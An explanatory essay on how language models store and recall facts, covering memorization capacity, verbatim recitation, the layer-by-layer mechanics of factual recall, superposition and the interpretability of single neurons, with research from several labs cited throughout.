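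### What a small network leaves out

More training corrects the error about the salmon only if the network has enough hidden units. A hidden layer with two units can hold only two modes. Such a network gives "salmon can fly" a value of 0.5 however long it trains, because a different choice of modes would make its total error larger.

The squared singular values add up to 12, and the two broad modes account for 10 of that. A third hidden unit would reduce the squared error by only 1, because it could separate the canary from the salmon but would not help with the plants. A detail that sets one item apart therefore takes up as much room as a broad distinction but reduces the error less. This would fit reports that neurons split into narrower ones as language models grow.

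Some categories are too small or too noisy for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*ᶠ properties, among *N*ₒ items and *N*ᶠ properties in total. They showed that what matters is the category's coherence:

*C* = SNR × *K*ₒ*K*ᶠ / √(*N*ₒ*N*ᶠ)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is higher when the shared properties are common inside the category and rare outside it. The network learns the category only if its coherence, *C*, is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a group of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. If the group had only 30 items, its coherence would be 0.95 and the network couldn't learn it.

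The theory also defines typicality. An item is typical of a category if it lies far along the contrast that defines the category, such as bird against fish. An item's typicality is a weighted count of its properties, much like the scores Rosch and Mervis gave to furniture, except that the whole body of training data determines the weights. The network responds more strongly to typical items.

Shared storage also makes new facts spread to other items. Suppose the network learns that a canary has some new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property change. The network will then assign the property to other items in proportion to how much their hidden patterns overlap with the canary's. If it had learned only "living thing" before this, it gives every item the full value of 1. If it had also learned "animal or plant", the salmon still gets 1 but the oak gets only 0.21.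 If it had learned everything in the table, the salmon gets 0.37 and the oak 0.14. Even a network that answers every original question correctly still spreads the new property somewhat, although further training on that property could remove the effect.

### How far this carries over to transformers

The equations hold for a linear network that learns slowly from very small starting weights and is trained on every item equally often. Transformers are not linear, and their training text mentions some things millions of times and others once. Saxe and colleagues say that a linear network can't handle context or keep track of who did what to whom in an event, and language models have to do both.

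The organisation of knowledge seems to carry over in part. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy much like Collins and Quillian's tree. They measured how often pairs of words appear near each other, relative to chance. On average, this measure fell by about 70 per cent with each extra step between two words in the hierarchy.

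They derived how word vectors should be arranged from this pattern alone. The strongest direction that separates groups of organisms should distinguish plants from animals, and weaker ones should distinguish birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested the prediction on small hierarchies of 15 words each. It held well above chance for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. It also held for the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B, a small language model, uses to score each possible next word.

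In an earlier paper, Kiho Park and colleagues argued that models have a similar arrangement because it lets them switch from "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart reproduced the pattern closely from word statistics, so a model may need no special mechanism for hierarchies. This is fairly good evidence that associations between words shape a transformer's categories, but weaker evidence about how it stores facts. Nava and Wyart examined vectors for unambiguous nouns in a finished model, and did not show how transformers acquire this arrangement during training.

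Shared structure doesn't always come first. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. The networks memorised the examples first and learned to solve new ones only after much more training, a delay the researchers called grokking. One likely reason is that each number appears in sums with every possible answer, so knowing one of the two numbers in a sum makes no answer more likely than another. Facts about animals are different, because knowing that something is a bird helps to predict a good deal about it.

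### How much a language model can hold

A language model has far more than two hidden units, but its capacity is still limited. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and recording something that the model already expects with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. In the invented example of the basketball players, the category alone gave Duke a probability of 57 per cent and Butler 8 per cent. Recording that a player went to Duke would then take about 0.8 bits, compared with more than 3.6 for Butler. A good stereotype therefore lets a model store typical facts in fewer bits than exceptions.

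In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on controlled sets of discrete facts. They found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. The models could also use the stored facts in later tasks.

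A model can appear to remember a text when it has only learned how such texts usually go. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore separated what a model knows about its particular training data, which they call unintended memorization, from what it knows about the process that produced the data. To measure capacity, they trained models on random sequences, which have no general pattern to learn, so anything a model can predict about them must be memorized. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

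Other estimates differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data test and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter for its small transformers, though it treats this as the amount they achieved, not a ceiling. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the usual range. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. So a model's size sets only a rough limit on what it knows, which also depends heavily on its training.

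Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the amount of text that models learn from. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could memorise roughly one bit for every 500 tokens, so it has to rely on regularities for nearly everything else.

Morris and colleagues observed this pressure when they trained models on increasing amounts of real text. The models memorised datasets that fit within their capacity. When the datasets exceeded that capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. This is compatible with Saxe and colleagues' account, in which a network learns shared structure first, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Saxe and colleagues describe successive stages in the training of one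 network.

Capacity figures don't show how a model stores information. A random sequence has no typical value, so a model that reproduces one must have stored its particulars. But the model could still have spread those particulars over weights it also uses for thousands of other sequences.

### Text recalled word for word

The strongest evidence that language models store specific details is that they can recite some of their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. These included names with phone numbers, passages of code, and long random identifiers. Some appeared in only one training document, though sometimes many times within it.

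A model could not produce a specific random identifier from a stereotype. Knowing what such strings usually look like would give it the right length and kinds of characters, but its chance of guessing every character would be negligible. This rules out the extreme version of the claim, that models store only what is typical.

In a later study, Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Models recited more when they were larger, when the text had occurred more often, and when the prompt contained more of the preceding words. The effect of repetition fits the theory of error correction, since a passage that occurs a hundred times changes the weights a hundred times. Because prompt length matters, a model may have memorised a passage and still fail to produce it from a short prompt, so a test that finds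 no recitation is weak evidence that the model has memorised nothing.

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the human hippocampus stores such particulars separately from general knowledge. A standard transformer has no separate store for them, so the weights that hold an identifier also hold other things the model has learned.

Someone who thinks models store associations could also describe a recited passage as a chain of very specific ones, in which each stretch of words makes the next word nearly certain. Such a chain differs from a discrete fact, which a model could retrieve given any part of it and use in a new sentence. In an earlier part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, one for each person. The models learned to recite the biographies but could answer very few questions about the people, even after practising on questions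 about other people. They did much better when the training data included several differently worded versions of each biography.

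## How a language model recalls a fact

A model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked, as happened with the invented biographies. Researchers have followed single questions through a model's layers to learn how it reaches an answer. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are now old and small, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated parts of it on newer models.

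The questions are usually unfinished sentences, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The Colosseum is the subject, the rest of the sentence gives the relation, and the model should supply the object, Italy.

### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 processed about 1,200 sentences of this kind and how GPT-J processed about as many, using only sentences that each model completed correctly.

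Geva and colleagues found that the model first builds a description of the subject at the last position of its name. A long name may take up several positions, and attention heads at the last one can read all the others. The early MLP layers then add attributes to the residual stream there. To identify these attributes, they compared the vector at that position with the model's vector for every word in its vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer, and took the 50 best matches. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

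In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 matches were less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero, that share fell by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

Next, information about the relation reaches the last position of the sentence, and then attention heads there extract the answer from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues found this order by blocking attention from the last position to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation's words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject's words lowered it by up to 60 per cent, and the effect peaked in later layers.

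In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 sentences, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector that matched the answer more closely than any other word. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates.

A model processes text from left to right, so it brings up many attributes of the Colosseum before it reaches the words "country of", which then select one of them. This fits the view that models store associations, but a program that looks up facts in a table could also copy a whole row and then pick one column.

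In GPT-2, the matches for the Sukarno bundle included "Indonesia", where he was the first president, and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A row about Sukarno in a table would probably not contain the capital of Thailand, while a set of associations about South-East Asian politics easily could. One list is weak evidence, though, and comparing a vector with the vocabulary gives only a rough idea of what the vector holds.

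### What has held up

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that in newer models, the same two places matter most for recall in every language model tested: the early layers at the subject's name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. It also covers LLaVA models, which are language models with an image system attached. When the subject came from a picture, only the second place was active, apparently because the information arrived too late for the early layers to use.

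The role of each type of layer varies more between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers contribute most to recall in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Even in Geva's study, some attention heads had weights that linked a subject's name directly to the answer, and the heads with the most links had hundreds. The three-step outline is still standard, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it.

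Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how much processing a subject's name needs before the model can recall a fact about it. They gave 2,000 sentences each to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, including "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each sentence, they looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vector at the name's position and still get the same answer, in this case "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the earlier work.

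The researchers then tried to skip intermediate layers by giving them vectors from a sentence about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts still needed several layers. For about four facts in five, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across several layers, and they call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". This goes a little further than their experiment supports. A layer might be necessary because it holds part of a fact, or only because it converts the vector into a form that later layers can use. They also don't know whether models normally use the backup routes.

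### MLP layers as a lookup table

The best case for discrete storage starts from the design of the MLP layer. Geva and three other co-authors had made the argument in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each neuron has a list of input weights, which they treat as a key, and adds a fixed vector, which they treat as a value. If **k**ᵢ is the key of neuron *i* and **x** the residual stream, the neuron fires with strength

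*a*ᵢ = *f*(**k**ᵢ · **x**)

The product **k**ᵢ · **x** is large when the residual stream resembles the key, and the function *f* turns most negative results into zero or nearly zero. A neuron whose key matched only the Colosseum and whose value made only "Italy" more likely would be a discrete record.

However, a database returns only the rows that match a query, while every neuron whose key partly matches adds some of its value. The equation therefore describes a lookup table if the keys are narrow and a store of associations if they are broad. Geva and her co-authors found that a layer usually blends many values. In at least 68 per cent of their examples, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every neuron in it.

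In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues searched for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by how much the right answer's probability rose as they increased the neuron's firing from zero to its normal strength, and kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons made the model less likely to give the fact, and amplifying them made it more likely. This is evidence that a few neurons can matter a good deal to one fact, but it doesn't show that they affect only that fact. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and did not explore how the neurons interact.

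Jingcheng Niu and colleagues replied in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They applied the same methods to grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" goes with a noun, and could alter a model's grammatical choices in much the same way. If the method also finds "knowledge neurons" for a rule of agreement, finding them for the capital of France is poor evidence that the model stores facts separately. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP weights hold complex patterns, some grammatical and some about meaning, and that the thesis was at best an oversimplification. Their result doesn't rule out that a model keeps some facts in specialized neurons.

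An MLP layer can work as a lookup table for facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP layer can recover any part of a discrete three-part fact from the other two with 100 per cent accuracy. The construction uses three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer, so 1,000 subjects and 100 answers would need 300,000 neurons, about two thirds of all the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues give a practical method for building layers that store chosen facts, but they say it is still unclear how trained models do this.

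Trained models are also worse than such a table at recalling facts in reverse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" usually could not answer questions that required "B is A". A layer built to recover every part of a fact would not have this problem. Trained models may have it because training on "A is B" strengthens the recall pathway from A's name to B but not one from B to A.

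The key-value view still has some appeal. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a model's own neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as features that researchers extract with a separate tool. But an interpretable neuron may still have a broad meaning, such as anything to do with Italy.

### One function for each relation

After the early layers have built up the Colosseum's vector, the model has to get from that vector to "Italy". Evan Hernandez and colleagues did the research behind the MIT News report on shared linear functions. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the function for a relation *r* is

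**o** = **W**ᵣ**s** + **b**ᵣ

Here **s** is the vector at the subject's position and **o** is an estimate of the final vector, which the model uses to predict the next word. The table of numbers **W**ᵣ and the vector **b**ᵣ are the same for all subjects. Hernandez and colleagues estimated both from a few examples by measuring how small changes in the subject's vector altered the output. They checked whether the function gave the same answers as the model for other subjects. According to MIT News, it retrieved the correct information more than 60 per cent of the time.

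Only the first term, **W**ᵣ**s**, depends on the subject. The second term pushes every answer in the same direction, towards the words that usually go with the relation. Both terms turned out to be necessary. A linear function also gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If a little-known player's vector is close to that of a typical player, the function for "went to the college of" will produce something close to the typical answer for him. A model can fill in a missing detail this way without a separate table of averages.

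The function failed for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time, so the model must decode those names in some more complicated way. The linear methods may fail here because few companies share a chief executive, whereas many landmarks share a country, which leaves less of a common pattern for one function to capture.

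Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2025 that these functions tend to work for a relation once its subjects and objects have appeared together often enough in the training text, at least 1,000 times for one model they studied and 2,000 for another. This fits the idea that models store associations, which grow stronger as things occur together. The finding is weaker evidence about rare facts, where models most often fill in details.

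### Adding up weak evidence

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how the parts of a model combine at the last position of the sentence. The residual stream is a sum of the parts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each attention head directly added to each word's logit and split that contribution by the position it came from. They used 106 sentences covering ten relations and worked mostly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023.

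Some heads read mainly the subject and raised the scores of words connected with it, regardless of which fact the sentence was about. One such head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the sentence was about his country. When Chughtai and colleagues took a head that normally picks out an athlete's sport and applied it to the vector for the Colosseum, its top word was "fight".

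Other heads responded mainly to the relation. In a sentence ending "plays the sport of", one of them raised the scores of football and baseball, but also of chess and guitar, which people also play. These heads did not raise the athlete's own sport above the others. A further group of heads responded to both the subject and the relation, and the MLP layers at the last position raised the scores of many answers that suited the relation.

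A toy version with invented logits shows how this can produce the right answer when neither source would do so alone:

| Next word | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| France | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Gladiator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1% |

The model would answer "Rome" with the subject's contribution alone, and would give Italy a probability of 24 per cent. It would answer "France" with the relation's contribution alone, and would give Italy 21 per cent. Only Italy gets a contribution from both, which raises its probability to 75 per cent.

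The real model's logits have a similar pattern. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania is a country and Rome is the city where the Colosseum stands, so each matches part of the prompt. In a table of discrete facts, neither would be close to the answer.

Across all the sentences, the heads that read the subject supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's logit, the heads that read the relation 24 per cent, the mixed heads 27 per cent and the MLP layers 30 per cent. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit. Removing the direct contribution of any of the four raised the model's error. For sentences about countries, the error rose to about eight times its normal level without the relation heads' direct contribution, and to three and a half times without the subject heads'.

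The same sum produces a stereotyped error when the subject contributes little, as with the obscure basketball player. If the name of an obscure Italian amphitheatre adds only a quarter as much to Italy's total as the Colosseum's does, that total falls to 3.75 while France's stays at 4, and the model answers "France".

France is the typical answer to the question, but the type of subject can have a typical answer too. The amphitheatre of El Jem is in Tunisia. Suppose the word "amphitheatre" alone adds 3 to Italy's score, as the Colosseum's name did, and the relation adds 3 to Italy but only 1 to Tunisia. The name "El Jem" must then add more than 5 to Tunisia for Tunisia to outscore Italy. A model could therefore associate El Jem with Tunisia and still put it in Italy.

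These errors are predictions from the account rather than observations, since Chughtai and colleagues kept only sentences for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. They also acknowledge that their boundaries between kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary. In a larger Pythia model, heads that read only the relation's words often favoured the right answer, because other heads had already copied information about the subject to those words. The sources of evidence may be harder to separate in today's much larger models, although the residual stream still adds them up.

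### What causal tracing shows

Much of the evidence that facts are stored in MLP layers comes from causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same sentence. The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves all its vectors. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so the model no longer gives the right answer. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores one saved vector and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

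If the recovery is large, the restored vector carried enough information to bring back the answer. Meng and colleagues found large recoveries at the last position of the subject's name, particularly in the MLP layers there, and at the last position of the sentence. This is causal evidence, which is stronger than a correlation between a vector and an answer.

But a vector in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers added to it, so restoring it shows where information is present during the run, and only indirectly which weights stored it. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* reports that other researchers could change a fact by editing weights outside the location that causal tracing identified. Hochman and colleagues suggest that such an edit works by changing a step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

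Causal tracing also misses whatever the noise leaves intact. In the toy example, blurring "the Colosseum" removes the subject's contribution, so the probability of "Italy" falls from 75 to 21 per cent, and restoring the subject's vector brings it back. The relation's contribution is the same in all three runs, so causal tracing doesn't detect it, even though the model would answer "Rome" instead of "Italy" without it. Because the method compares one subject with noise, it finds what distinguishes that subject but is poor at finding what all subjects share, and so can make a fact look more separate from other facts than it is.

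### How a name leads to a sport

The sum starts from the Colosseum's contribution of 3 to Italy. It is harder to tell whether that contribution comes from a separate record. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to find out neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding* (2023). They studied how Pythia-2.8b gets from an athlete's name to a sport, using about 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. They narrowed the lookup to five early MLP layers, which got 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes right.

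A language model can't infer an athlete's sport from regularities among first names and surnames. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did. The model therefore has to memorise particular combinations of first name and surname.

The third post in Google DeepMind's series reports several results against the simplest possibility, that certain neurons act much like rows in a table, each recognising a full name and bringing up everything the model knows about that person. Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model worse, so later layers were using the output of earlier ones. The team also switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. Mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The only two facts with moderate overlap were the year the NBA drafted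 him and a year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

The team also considered that the early layers might scramble each name, so that two Michaels no longer looked alike, and that later layers would then look up the scrambled version. If so, a simple classifier should have been unable to read the sport from the residual stream until the lookup began. Instead, its accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. This result didn't rule out a looser version of the idea, which the team found very hard to test.

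One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It fired more for baseball players than for other athletes, and switching it off raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also fired on text unrelated to baseball, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" heading.

The results partly support both views. Separate facts about Jordan used separate neurons, as discrete storage predicts, at least within one subject. But the baseball neuron was used for many athletes, as associative storage predicts. The team's best guess was that the early layers work as a lookup table with little further structure to interpret, though they could not rule such structure out. A lookup table like this is weak evidence for discrete records, for the same reason that a memorised random sequence is.

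### Two steps and familiar names

Some questions need more than one fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a more readable approximation and traced how features influenced each other. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

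That switch shows that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step and could combine the same "capital" features with a different state. A direct link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" could not explain it. A database can also look up the state first and then its capital, so the experiment is not evidence for one kind of storage over another. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, alongside the one through Texas. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, similarly found that models often take shortcuts on reasoning questions instead of recalling the facts they need.

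Lindsey and colleagues also traced what makes a model decline to answer. In Haiku, features that promote saying "I don't know" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. The "known entity" features suppressed this default when the model was asked about Michael Jordan's sport, and it answered "basketball". Nothing suppressed the default for a made-up person called Michael Batkin, and the model said it did not know his sport. This fits the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

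The signal can misfire when a name is familiar but the model lacks the detail requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous image-recognition paper written by other people. They traced the error partly to features that respond to Karpathy's name and suppress the default refusal. Their method is approximate, and they estimate that it gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions they tried.

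The wrong answer was typical, since Karpathy had also worked on recognising images. The familiarity signal helps to explain why the model answered at all, and additive recall plausibly explains why it gave that particular answer. Karpathy's name and the request for a paper would both make well-known papers from his field more likely answers, whether or not he wrote them.

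## What single neurons contribute

The neuron that helped Pythia recognise baseball players also fired on the "External links" headings of Wikipedia pages. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models.

If a language model stores knowledge as associations, things that share a neuron should be related, as two baseball players are. But the model might instead put things wherever it has room, in which case a shared neuron would not be evidence that it links them.

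### Packing unrelated things together

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons, because it gives each feature a combination of neurons instead of one of its own. *The Story So Far*, a blog post about this research, gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, so this saves nothing, but four neurons have six pairs and 100 neurons have 4,950. With four neurons, a network could use this code:

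| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tulip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tax | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron can detect cats by adding the values of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting 1 from the sum. A cat gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while a chair gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The code fails when two concepts occur together. A chair and a violin together turn on all four neurons, so the cat detector gives 1 although there is no cat.

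Such collisions are unusual if the concepts are rare. If the six occur independently and each appears in 1 per cent of texts, two or more appear together in only 2.5 per cent of the texts that contain any of them. The figure would be 90 per cent if each appeared in half of all texts. Most things that people write about are rare, so a language model could benefit a lot from a code like this.

In the table, neuron 1 responds to cats, chairs and tulips, but this grouping is arbitrary, and the network could have assigned the pairs in any other order. Keeping related things on separate neurons even helps slightly, because chairs and tables turn up together and the network would often confuse them if they shared a neuron. Superposition therefore predicts nearly the opposite of what we would expect from a store of associations.

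A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features to represent. It could represent one feature with positive activations in both neurons, and the other with a positive activation in the first and a negative one in the second. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

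### Why researchers turned to learned features

Early attempts to interpret neurons one at a time had little success. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's firing. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated how interpretable neurons in a small one-layer model were on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

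Many researchers took superposition to be the reason and trained a second network to undo it. This second network is usually a sparse autoencoder. It compares a vector **x** from the model with a long list of candidate features, keeps the few that match best, and tries to rebuild the vector from those:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ + **b**

Here **d**₁ is the direction of the first feature, *f*₁ is how active it is, and **b** is a constant. Most of the *f* values are zero for any given text. There can be far more features than neurons, as with the 13 million features that Olah described in a Claude model.

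*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that learned features have drawbacks of their own. The vector rebuilt from them is only approximate, and what it leaves out is hard to interpret. One feature can also split into several narrower ones or absorb part of another. This makes it hard to tell how finely a model divides its knowledge, because the researcher chooses the number of features, whereas the number of neurons is part of the model. With more features, the researcher may find separate ones for neighbourhoods instead of only one for "San Francisco".

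### One meaning with offshoots

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had turned away from neurons by mistake. Cammarata is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He helped propose superposition, and some of the evidence he now rejects is his own. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. One of its neurons fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others used it as a standard example of one neuron responding to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle both have. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New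 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. According to a later revision of the essay, the neuron does still detect cats and cars, because they share the V shape.

The 2020 paper had one example of a feature apparently stored among unrelated neurons. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of this kind.

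He explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its mixture of "iy" and "do it yourself" arbitrary. Rosch and Mervis described categories whose members overlap in the same kind of chain.

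To see how limited capacity affects a network's neurons, Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. In larger versions, the car neuron split into neurons for particular cars. Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts much the same for a linear network with too few hidden units.

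This is better evidence for shared storage than a neatly labeled neuron in a trained model, because Cammarata changed how much room the network had and the grouping changed as the hypothesis predicts. But the evidence comes from image models, and pictures of cars do look alike. Language models also store arbitrary pairings, such as a player and his college, which visual or verbal similarity would not help a network group.

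### Strong and weak firing

When a neuron in a language model responds to things related to its main subject, it mostly fires weakly. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for stories of other voyages, or for steam engines and other technology of the time. Another fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. This looks like a gradient from typical to less typical cases, but firing strength doesn't measure how typical people think something is.

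To estimate how common such neurons are, Cammarata made preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counted each neuron twice, because neurons in newer models can fire in either direction. In an older model, a neuron's firing depends on one match between its input weights and the residual stream. In Qwen and Llama models, it depends on two:

*a*ᵢ = SiLU(**g**ᵢ · **x**) × (**u**ᵢ · **x**)

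The first factor, SiLU(**g**ᵢ · **x**), is a gate. It is close to zero when **g**ᵢ · **x** is strongly negative, and close to **g**ᵢ · **x** when that is large and positive. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron with an open gate can add its fixed vector or subtract it. These two directions are the neuron's poles, and they can mean different things.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that these figures depend on how much weak firing one counts and on what one regards as a single job. For example, the same idiom in two languages could count as one job or two. His tool also sometimes mistakenly gave the Titanic neuron unrelated jobs because it analysed only the preceding words, when the neuron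 was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

A bigger worry is that people are good at finding a common theme after the fact. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on scrambled-looking characters from web addresses. The mixture seemed arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. That explanation is satisfying, and the decoding is hard to fake. But as with Murphy and Medin's plum and lawnmower, a persistent observer can nearly always find some property shared by the things a neuron fires on.

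A neuron can also have a real theme that isn't about meaning. "Pr" is a piece of spelling and a V is a shape, and neither is a stereotype of a category. Even if Cammarata is right that things in the same neuron are related, they may be related in a way that no person would use to organise facts.

### Testing the descriptions

One way to guard against invented themes is to describe what a neuron does and then use the description to predict its behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only part of its MLP layers for each word. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which came out in November as a companion to his essay.

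Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and describe them in plain language. A second model then used each description to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom mentions, say, Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" would help to pick out the passages that make a Colorado neuron fire. Telling them from passages about Utah would be harder.

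Their simulation test is more demanding. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its real firing with what the second model guessed from the description. Where neurons fire strongly, the guesses repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if someone had merely read a theme into each neuron.

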